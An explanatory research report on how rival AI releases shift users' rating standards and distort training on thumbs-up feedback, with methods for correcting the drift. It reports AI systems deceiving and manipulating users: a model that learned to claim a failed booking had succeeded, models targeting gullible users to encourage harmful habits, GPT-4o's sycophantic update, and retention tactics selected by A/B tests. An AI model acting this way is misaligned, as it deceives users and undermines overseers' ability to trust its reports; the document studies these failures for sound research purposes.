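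Reward models can also lose accuracy quickly even when they learn from comparative ratings. A model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its latest batch of saved conversations, but only 56% to 58% in the three later batches. For live conversations, its accuracy on later batches was 50% to 51%, about the same as guessing. The annotators' guidelines had hardly changed, so the drop was probably due to new kinds of conversation and answer. Although comparative ratings cancel out the rater's standard, they therefore don't stay useful indefinitely. In a separate A/B test, training on prompts from the latest version's users gave 10.6% more engagement on the second measure than training on prompts from earlier versions' users.

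Nobody appears to have published a case of a company tracing a training fault to a rival's release. The table lists effects that follow from the rating formula separately from those that Cursor and Meta have observed.

| Problem | Derived effect of a rival's release | Observed, without a link to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model credits the wrong trait | Traits that were common before the release look better than they are | Meta's thumbs models could score the type of conversation instead of the answer |
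| Model avoids judgment | Harsher users make avoidance pay better than an attempt | Composer made broken tool calls and put off risky edits |
| Fixed threshold distorts the training data | Tasks on which the rival is strong drop out | Selecting prompts by average score gave Meta too much role-play |

### How much users' feedback can teach

These problems would matter less if models could learn little from users' feedback, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn. Han and colleagues have strong evidence that a reward model can predict users' reactions. They used a reward model trained on heart reactions to score ten versions of Meta's assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests. Because those tests compare users over the same period, the correlation doesn't show whether the scores would still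 predict reactions if users' standards changed.

Training on the predictions also increased the number of hearts users gave, but it lowered the assistant's helpfulness score. With a small weight on hearts, users gave 9.7% more and helpfulness fell by 4%. With a larger weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, so the assistant said "bye" more often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

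Written feedback contains more information than a click, but researchers also disagree about its value. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that using the content of users' complaints improved a model on short test questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such disappointing results are partly due to how researchers evaluate the answers. They asked models to revise flawed answers with and without real users' feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% with feedback and 26% without it. But when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

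The figures for real feedback are uncertain because the automated check on whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a human annotator. For deliberately damaged answers, where the right correction was known, agreement was good and feedback still helped. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) already builds on the idea by training personal agents while people use them, drawing on repeated questions and corrections as well as explicit feedback.

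In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models spent between two weeks and a year doing 30 tasks a day for simulated users and training each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. One judge read the users' reactions but counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed. A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five models stayed close to the best achievable level for two weeks, but then declined slowly because so few attempts qualified.

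The worst lessons came from customer-service tasks in which the simulated customer couldn't see whether the agent had done the job. The judge interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. Kongsilp concludes that learning from users worked only when the judge rejected failed attempts and the user could see the outcome.

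By that reasoning, a rival could sometimes make thumbs data better for training. The analyst's thumbs-down after her week with the other assistant reflects both a higher standard and a real omission. If the company removed the rival's entire effect from her ratings, it would also lose the information about the omission.

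## What a model learns when rivals shape what users expect

The analyst's thumbs-down could teach her assistant to find conflicting clauses, which would be an improvement. It could also teach the assistant to add a list that only looks like the rival's. What it learns depends on which answers get a thumbs-up from users who have tried the rival.

Suppose an answer has two traits, a and b, and its quality is q = w_a·a + w_b·b, where the weights show how much users care about each trait. Let the chance of a thumbs-up be p = σ(q − s), where σ is the logistic function and s is the standard users expect. A small improvement in a then raises p at the rate w_a·p(1 − p), and a small improvement in b raises it at the rate w_b·p(1 − p). Changing s changes both rates but not their ratio. So if approval is the only reward, a rival that raises everyone's standard without changing the weights doesn't change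 which trait training favours.

A rival does change this if it makes users care about different things, as when the analyst starts to look for conflicts. It can also change whose tastes matter most. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, so training raises approval most by pleasing users who are undecided. If users who try the rival go from approving of 95% of answers to 73%, their factor rises from about 0.05 to 0.20. A small improvement that they care about then adds about four times as many thumbs-up as before, and a reward model that predicts average approval will push the assistant towards their tastes.

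Rivals could lead a company to reinforce at least three behaviours in its model: copying the rival's most visible traits, agreeing more with users, and discouraging users from trying alternatives. OpenAI's experience in 2025 is the best-documented case of a company training on users' approval under competitive pressure.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined the reward signal based on thumbs data with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), engineers chose the final version by building many candidates and putting the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests into an A/B test. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers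 and were more likely to return the next day.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt wrong because it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. OpenAI's account is milder. It says some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the A/B result.

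HH reached all users on 25 April. Complaints about absurd flattery began at once, and by 28 April OpenAI was restoring the March version, GG. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

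OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, it added that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good.

The A/B test assigned users at random, so HH won because users preferred its answers, not because the groups differed in their exposure to rivals. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the test may have correctly measured what the average user liked in the short term.

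### The code red and user signals

Later that year, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. It flattered users less, and many of them protested the change. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told staff the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. One of his goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

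In November Google released Gemini 3, which overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Goldman (2025) reported on 2 December that Altman had responded with a "code red" of his own. OpenAI's chief research officer said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared others before.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account of Altman's memo. Low (2025) reposted it as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Altman told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He gave topping LM Arena as an example of what this should achieve. According to the Journal, these signals include one-click feedback.

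GPT-4o's earlier success had relied heavily on a different signal, users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on the results. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". One person who worked on the model called the resulting increase in daily users a "wow" bump. According to the Journal, some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI said it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced the feedback with expert review and safety systems.

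These events show that competition put pressure on what OpenAI chose to optimise, but not that using Gemini or any other rival distorted the ratings ChatGPT's users gave. LUPO relied on users' choices between answers, in which each user's standard cancels out. The Journal nevertheless links OpenAI's reliance on user feedback to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Replacing thumbs ratings with such choices may therefore protect training from changes in users' standards without protecting it from their preference for flattery.

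### Copying what users can see

Some evidence suggests that training on users' choices improves the qualities users notice more than those experts measure. According to the Journal, early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LM Arena. The gain may reflect a useful improvement, such as clearer writing, that a science test may not measure. But a company that tries to top LM Arena has a direct incentive to adopt whatever traits win votes against its rivals.

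The danger is greatest when users can see a trait but can't easily check its quality. The analyst can see at once whether a summary lists conflicting clauses, but checking the list may take an hour. Suppose users like her give a thumbs-up to 50% of summaries without a list and 75% of summaries with an accurate one. When the listed conflicts are invented, users who don't check still approve of 75% of summaries, but users who do check approve of only 10%. If a fifth of users check, summaries with invented conflicts get a 62% approval rate, which is higher than the rate for summaries without a list. Their rate falls below 50% only when more than about 38% of users check.

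An accurate list of conflicts still gets higher ratings than an imitation, so a model will learn to find the conflicts if it can and to imitate such a list if it can't. Ratings are therefore most likely to reward imitation on tasks where the rival really is better.

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing a model's answers before and after a rival's release that could show whether ratings made the model more like the rival. Even if the answers became more similar, ratings might not be the cause, because engineers also study competitors' products and copy features deliberately. A convincing test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, one on ratings from users who had tried the rival and the other on ratings from users who hadn't, and compare their answers.

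### Whether users get used to agreement

If a rival flatters its users, they might find an honest assistant cold when they return to it. The closest evidence is about users' satisfaction with other people, not with other assistants. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the agreeable AI then rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one.

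They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so they seem to have rated this alternative to the AI lower even though it had not changed. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the difference to participants' feeling almost as well understood by the AI as by the people around them. The effect was small, however, and the study did not test whether people used to an agreeable AI rate a less agreeable one lower.

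In a separate experiment, 500 people talked to all three AIs without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to cite its objective advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people don't want unlimited agreement. Their 1,500 participants made decisions, such as how to invest or share money, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and others after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it. Users found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

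These results are compatible because Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreement with neutrality, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared agreement with even more agreement. Users' approval may rise with agreement up to some level and then fall. If so, training on approval would push a model to that level and no further. Competition would make models more agreeable indefinitely only if each rival's release raised that level.

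Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. This is the best evidence against such a spiral. But it covers only first replies about economic decisions, and flattery may matter more in long personal conversations.

A change in who rates could have the same effect as a change in taste. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed flattery, saw it as manipulation and stopped using AI for anything but practical tasks. Consider a product whose users differ in what they want:

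| | Thumbs-up for a validating answer | Thumbs-up for a candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want validation | 90% | 40% |
| Users who want candour | 60% | 70% |
| Average when 15 of 100 want validation | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Average after 17 who want candour leave | 65.4% | 64.6% |

At first, the candid answer gets more thumbs-up ratings than the validating one. Then a more candid rival attracts 17 of the 85 users who want candour, and the validating answer gets more, although nobody who stayed has changed their mind. Training on the later ratings would make the assistant more flattering because some of the users who want candour have left for the rival.

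But ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and trained on published datasets, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect when a company trains on its own users' clicks, but it does mean that an agreeable model is weak evidence of a problem with ratings.

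*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of sycophancy that doesn't involve rewards for agreement. In its model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised, and users can't tell how reliable it is in their own field. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe. It does best by exaggerating away from those beliefs if users check all answers equally often. By that logic, a second assistant could encourage sycophancy in the first if people consult it mainly when an answer surprises them.

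### Keeping users from looking elsewhere

A/B tests can also select for behaviour that keeps users without helping them. A company tries many small changes to a model and its instructions, and releases the ones that bring more people back. Helpful changes do this, but so do follow-up questions that prolong a finished conversation, and confident guesses where "I don't know" would have sent the user to another assistant. The company can select for these behaviours without intending to, because it chooses changes by whether people return.

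How much of the gain is real depends on what varies among the candidates. Let each version's return rate depend on h + k, where h is how helpful it is and k is everything else that brings people back. If h and k vary independently and follow bell curves, selecting versions by return rate takes this share of the average gain from k:

Var(k) / (Var(h) + Var(k)).

If k varies twice as widely as h, the share is 4 / (1 + 4), or 80%. Real improvements in helpfulness are hard to make, so candidates may differ less in h than in k. This selection is limited because a test between two versions gives only one decision, but it becomes stronger if a company runs many tests or trains directly on predictions of who will return.

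When there is a strong rival, users who leave are less likely to come back, so the company has more reason to select models for retention. HH partly fits this argument, since users were more likely to return to it daily and the Model Behavior team found it too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI told the Times that it tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. The return rate can help a company notice when its thumbs-up share has risen because unhappy users left, but making it a target also rewards keeping users by means other than being useful.

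No published evidence shows that a model has learned through A/B tests to discourage people from trying competitors. *DarkBench* (2025) tests chatbots for related manipulative behaviour, including "brand bias", such as promoting the developer's own products over competitors', and "user retention", such as trying to befriend users to prolong conversations. To test for the behaviour more directly, researchers could ask successive versions of an assistant for help with tasks that a rival does better or for free, and record how often each version mentions the rival. Thumbs data can't replace such a test, because users rarely know which alternative an answer left out.

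### Models that learn to manipulate their raters

Training on approval can teach a model to deceive users. In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained model with KTO on the thumbs ratings of simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool's output and tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

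In another setting, users discussed harmful habits with the model as if it were a therapist. Only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging the habit, and the descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

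Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming. They used only simulated users, designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that training can produce feedback gaming, but not how often it does. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports similar targeting in a different training set-up. It contrasts this with the usual case in empathy training, where the model can't see which users want validation. In theory, the model then learns from an average over all types of user, as in the example of validating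 and candid answers.

Data from real users show that people can approve of harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined rated Claude conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This is consistent with Meta's finding that thumbs-up cluster around flattery and goodbyes at the end of conversations.

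The ratings were more informative when users recognised the harm. Approval was much lower than average in conversations where people had acted on the AI's words or adopted its moral judgments, often with signs of regret. It was higher than average where people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

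Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and selected those the preference model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. A preference model trained for broader goals than users' approval therefore avoided the bias in the raw thumbs ratings, but it didn't make disempowering answers much rarer either.

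### A moving or a fixed target

Companies still have to decide whether "good" in their training data should mean what users currently approve of. The analyst's example supports defining it that way. Her higher standard reflects something she has learned about what AI can do, and she will probably still want the conflicts listed next year. A company that trained its model to satisfy her old standard would be building a product she no longer wants. Users also know their own purposes better than a company does, and a company that ignores their changing judgment when it defines "good" is deciding for them what they should want.

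Conlon and Schwardmann's main result gives some reason to trust users. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though the chatbot was sycophantic. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether approval of disempowering conversations reflects short-term bias or a lasting wish to defer to AI.

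The case for a fixed target is strongest for honesty and safety. A false statement is still false when rival models have made users used to hearing it, and a user who wrongly believes that the assistant made her booking can't mark it down for lying. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising AI for people's well-being, warns that short-term approval can reward an assistant for moving from emotional support to endorsing a user's mistaken beliefs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases don't establish how much the chatbot contributed, but they show why a company might not let user approval decide how its model handles honesty and safety.

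Giving honesty a fixed weight in the reward doesn't guarantee that training will always favor honest answers. Suppose a thumbs-up adds 1 to the reward, honesty adds 0.12, and a rival's release raises users' standard for both honest and dishonest answers by one unit.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the release | 70% | 80% |
| Total reward before | 0.82 | 0.80 |
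| Approval after the release | 46% | 60% |
| Total reward after | 0.58 | 0.60 |

After the rival's release, the flattering answer gets a higher reward than the honest one, reversing the earlier order. The bonus and the log-odds gap between users' liking for the two answers haven't changed, but the rating curve is steeper near 50%, so the same gap now produces a larger difference in thumbs-up rates. A rival can cause this without flattering anyone, as long as it is good enough to make users less satisfied with the model's answers. Defenders of a fixed target can therefore argue for a minimum level of honesty that no amount of approval can offset.

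Fixed criteria have weaknesses too. The standard tests in Williams and colleagues' experiment did not detect the manipulation, and a test of last year's tasks may be a poor measure of what people need now. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period, as OpenAI proposed after the April rollback, would reveal some harms that users notice only later. But a longer period is also a less stable target, because it gives rivals more time to release models, standards more time to rise and dissatisfied users more time to leave.

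The best argument for keeping both current approval and fixed criteria is that they measure different things. Users are the best judges of tone, length and which features they want, so their current approval can guide those choices. Fixed criteria can cover accuracy, honesty and safety, which users may lack the information to judge. The company needs both measures to notice when approval rises while honesty falls, which means users like something it shouldn't reinforce.

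Measuring both approval and honesty only helps if the company decides in advance which takes priority. OpenAI does this for releases with a rule that concerns about behaviour can block a launch. Training needs a similar rule, because if the reward just adds the two measures, enough approval can outweigh any fixed penalty for dishonesty.

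## Correcting the ratings

A company has to know how far its users' standard has moved, whether it wants to meet the current standard or hold its model to an earlier one. It can't measure this from ratings of the live product alone, so it also needs ratings of something that hasn't changed, or information about which rivals its users have tried.

### A frozen reference model

The most direct correction uses a frozen reference model, an old version that the company keeps running unchanged. In each period the company sends a small random share of users to the frozen model and everyone else to the live product, with the same page and the same buttons. It then computes

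corrected change = (live now − live before) − (frozen now − frozen before).

Re-anchoring corrects the live product's rating by subtracting the change in the frozen model's rating over the same period. In the example below, the frozen model's rating fell six points although the model hadn't changed, so ratings in general have become harsher. The live product's rating fell only one point, which is a gain of five points after the correction.

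| Thumbs-up share | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live product | 80% | 79% | −1 point |
| Frozen model | 78% | 72% | −6 points |
| Live product's lead | 2 points | 7 points | +5 points |

Calculating the change in log-odds gives a slightly different answer. The live product fell by 0.06 and the frozen model by 0.32, so the live product gained 0.26 relative to the frozen model. Under January's standard, it would have got 84% thumbs-up, compared with the 85% given by simple subtraction. The two methods differ more when the frozen model is much worse than the live product.

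The correction assumes that the frozen model does not change, but keeping the same version does not guarantee this. Chen and colleagues estimated that, on Chatbot Arena, answers from one date-stamped version of GPT-4 got about 4% shorter each month and answers from Llama 3 70B about 6% longer, after adjusting for the opponent, the prompt's length and whether the prompt was in English. New kinds of prompts or new settings could explain this. A company should therefore also freeze the hidden instructions, the tools and the length limits.

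The company should also draw a new random sample of users each period, because members of a holdback group may get used to the old version. New samples come straight from the live product, so they share everyone else's standard. But the switch itself may annoy them, and more so in June, when the two models differ more. The frozen model's ratings would then fall by more than the standard rose, and the live product's gain would look too large. Comparing users' ratings from their first day on the frozen model with those from later days would help detect this.

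Chen and colleagues tested re-anchoring on real votes from Arena. They took 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they used only the pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher votes became from month to month. They then subtracted these monthly changes from the votes on the model's own pairs.

Before the correction, "both are bad" votes were rising significantly for 17 of the 18 models, by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. The correction reduced the average to 0.19 points, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

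The test shows that unchanged models shared most of the drift. This doesn't prove that users' standards changed, since harder prompts would also have affected all the models. A company can correct for the shared drift without knowing its cause, because re-anchoring removes anything that affects both models equally. But the company can't attribute the frozen model's six-point fall to a particular rival.

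Re-anchoring can also correct training data. A reward model can estimate the chance of a thumbs-up as σ(score − s), with s for each month set beforehand from the frozen model's log-odds. In the example where approval of both long and short answers fell from 80% to 70%, the reward model would then give the two kinds of answer the same score.

### When the standard loosens

Standards can also fall, and raw ratings then exaggerate progress. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, everyone rated six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper in their field. The published idea was the same both times, but participants didn't know it would return.

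Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first round's ratings to adjust the system that selected the AI ideas, so that it would match those ratings. The ideas it then selected scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged idea's score also rose, by 0.44. Subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea from their change on the AI ideas gives a loss of 0.16.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains disappeared, but their data don't support so strong a claim. The 95% interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to +0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. The rise for the unchanged idea was also uncertain, with an interval from −0.12 to +1.01. Each person rated only one such idea, and an individual's rating had to change by about 4.4 points for the researchers to confidently tell the change from noise. Having each person rate four unchanged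 ideas twice, instead of one, could have roughly halved the random error in the correction.

Familiarity may also have made the subtraction too large. People may have rated the published idea higher the second time because it was easier to understand, even if their standard was the same. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas also appeared in both rounds, but the others were new and had no such advantage. Among AI ideas that appeared in only one round, the raw gain was 0.57. The corrected gain was 0.12, which was also well within what chance could produce.

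### Rating saved answers again

A frozen model still answers new questions every month. To hold the questions constant as well, a company can save a set of questions with their answers and have people rate them again periodically. If the share rated acceptable falls from 75% to 70%, the raters have become harsher or have learned to notice more faults.

School testing has long worked this way. The US national assessment, NAEP, has current scorers re-mark answers from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old ones. In 2020, for example, scorers re-marked nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 (NCES, *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*).

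When the same answers are rated twice, the company should compare the two approval rates. The usual statistic, the percentage of answers that get the same score both times, doesn't show whether approval has changed. If 10% of answers change from thumbs-up to thumbs-down and none change the other way, agreement is 90% and approval has fallen by ten points. If 5% change in each direction, agreement is still 90% but approval is unchanged.

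How a company chooses which answers to save and rate again also affects the measured change in approval. Suppose every answer has a 70% chance of a thumbs-up and standards never change. If the company saves equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers, approval seems to rise from 50% to 70% when people rate them again. Weighting the two groups by their original shares, 70% and 30%, removes the error.

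*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) examines how the design of such a study affects its results, and shows that the rate of exact agreement and a standard test of the difference in scores can both be seriously misleading. Reweighting gives the statistics the right average value, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

A company could have a paid panel rate saved answers mixed with new ones, so that the raters don't know which are old. Testing programmes similarly add answers already scored by experts to the live ones. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, these programmes use the results to retrain scorers, re-mark their work or dismiss them, and can also adjust scores for drift. AI companies can't retrain their users, so they would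 have to rely on adjusting the ratings.

A panel's standards may also change differently from those of users, who are trying to get their own work done, so panel members should use AI products about as much as users do. If some members return each time and others are new, comparing their ratings would show whether practice has made the returning members harsher. The company also has to remove questions whose correct answers have changed, since an answer that was accurate under last year's tax rules may now be wrong.

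### A choice and a separate verdict

Another approach is to show people the live product's answer beside the frozen model's, ask which is better, and then ask whether each one is acceptable. The choice measures the difference in quality, because the user's standard applies to both answers and cancels out. The second question then measures each answer against that standard.

Suppose people prefer the live product's answer to the frozen model's 62% of the time in both January and June, a lead of 0.5 in log-odds. Over the same months, the share who find the live answer acceptable falls from 73% to 62%, or from 1.0 to 0.5 in log-odds. The frozen model hasn't changed and the live product's lead over it is the same, so the live product hasn't changed either, and users' standard for an acceptable answer must have risen by 0.5.

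Marketing researchers use this format, called dual response, in surveys about hypothetical products. They ask people to choose a product first, and only then whether they would buy it. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, point out that when "none of these" is one of the choices, researchers can't tell which product the people who pick it liked best. "Both are bad" on Chatbot Arena has the same drawback.

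People seem to treat the two questions differently. Hung, Liu and colleagues found in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* that respondents considered their budget only when answering the second. The dual-response format also made the estimates 30% more efficient, according to Sawtooth Software's *All presentations* (2026).

Comparing AI answers can change people's verdicts on them. The analyst might accept a contract summary on its own but reject it beside one that lists the conflicting clauses. Asking other people to judge single answers would show how large this effect is. The calculation also assumes that people are as consistent in their choices as in their verdicts. If their choices are more consistent, half a unit on the choice question isn't the same as half a unit on the verdict question.

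### Anchor sets for automated judges

Companies also use language models as judges to score their products' answers. If a judge's scores stay the same while thumbs-up ratings fall, users have probably become harsher, unless the answers got worse in a way the judge can't detect. But the judge can change too, such as when its provider updates it without notice.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes checking the judge with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. In the main version, the judge re-scores one of 200 anchors after every five live answers. Since the anchors and their human scores are fixed, only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its scores and the human scores.

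Li measures the evidence for a change in the judge with a running total that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + λd after each anchor, where d is how far the judge's gap from the human score has moved from its starting average and λ is a weight chosen from earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the total doesn't grow on average, so a high total is evidence of a change. Li sets the alarm level so that the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the company checks. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of simulations where nothing had changed.

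In tests on ratings of chatbot answers, the method detected a switch to a different version of Gemini in all 60 runs. With only 50 anchors, re-scored once every 20 answers, it detected the switch in four. Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt, which made the product appear to get worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. The whole system cost about two-thirds as much as having the expensive judge score every answer.

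An automated judge can also compare each new version of a product with the same saved competitors. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, compares every new model with 20 fixed anchors on 70 prompts, for about $6.59. Its scores stay comparable as long as the anchors, the judge and its settings, and the scoring program stay the same, whereas a score on an ordinary leaderboard can change meaning as new models join.

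Neither method proves that the human scores are still right. As Li acknowledges, if people's idea of a good answer changes, a judge's scores can justifiably differ from old labels. The analyst's summary might have received a top score when nobody expected a list of conflicts. The company then needs new human scores for the same anchors, and the difference between the old and new scores measures drift.

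### Modelling users and products over time

Statistical adjustment can use ratings that a company already has. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, analysed more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to films between 1999 and 2005. In his model, a rating is

average + user effect(t) + film effect(t) + match between user and film.

If the average rating is 3.7 stars, a critical user rates films 0.3 below average, and a popular film is rated 0.5 above average, the model predicts 3.9 before considering the user's particular tastes. Both effects can change over time. The model uses a separate effect for each film in each period of about ten weeks, and a gradual trend plus a daily adjustment for each user.

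Koren used later ratings to test simplified versions of the model that left out the match between user and film. The typical error was 0.980 stars when user and film effects were constant. It fell to 0.977 when film effects could change, to 0.973 when users could also drift gradually, and to 0.961 with daily adjustments for each user. Changes in users therefore mattered more than changes in films, and much of the variation lasted only a day. Koren suggests that mood, the influence of other ratings given that day, or different people sharing an account could explain this.

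The model also helped explain why the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 to above 3.6 stars in early 2004. Long-standing customers had become more generous too, so new customers weren't the explanation. The match between users and films began to improve steadily at about that time, perhaps thanks to better recommendations. But the model also showed a single jump in the user and film effects, without showing its cause. Koren raises the possibility that Netflix had changed the descriptions attached to the stars. A company that uses such a model therefore also needs to record changes to its product's page and buttons.

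For thumbs data, a similar statistical model could predict the log-odds of approval from the version, the task, and the user group in each month. It needs versions that overlap in time. If an AI company moves everyone to a new version on the same day, the model can't separate the effect of a better version from that of more lenient users. Netflix had thousands of films that stayed the same while people kept rating them, so each film served as a fixed reference.

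Thumbs data are also much sparser than Netflix ratings. The average Netflix customer rated films on 40 different days, while someone who sends an assistant 1,000 messages and rates 0.6% of the answers leaves six ratings. That is too few to estimate a trend for one person, so a company would usually have to model groups of users.

A simpler adjustment is to give old ratings less weight. Koren tried this at various rates, and predictions were best with no reduction, because old ratings still helped reveal lasting tastes. Similarly, dropping last year's thumbs data would remove ratings based on an outdated standard, but could also discard useful information about what makes a good answer.

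### Event studies and exposure surveys

To find out whether a particular rival caused the drift, a company can use an event study, which compares ratings shortly before and after a release, ideally in two groups of users. Suppose approval falls from 70% to 60% among people who already used the rival's products, and from 80% to 78% among everyone else. Approval fell eight points more in the first group, and this is the estimated effect of the release on that group. The estimate is valid only if approval would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and it's too low if some people in the second group also try the new model.

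Large jumps happen in ordinary weeks too. When Chen and colleagues looked for sudden changes in Arena votes at 36 ordinary dates, 14% of the jumps were statistically significant at a level where chance should produce 5%. A company should run the same calculation on many dates without a release and check whether the jump at the release stands out. Even if it does, a price change or a news story in the same week could have caused it, and a slow rise in the standard may produce no visible jump.

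Asking users which other assistants they used that week measures exposure more directly. The company surveys a random sample of users, including people who never rate responses, and computes the approval rate separately for those who used the rival and those who didn't. It then averages the two rates, giving each group the same weight every month.

Suppose 20% of raters use the rival before a release and 40% use it afterwards. In both periods, approval is 60% among those raters and 80% among the rest. The raw average falls from 76% to 72%. If the later ratings are reweighted to the original 20% mix, the average stays at 76%, which correctly shows that the product hasn't changed.

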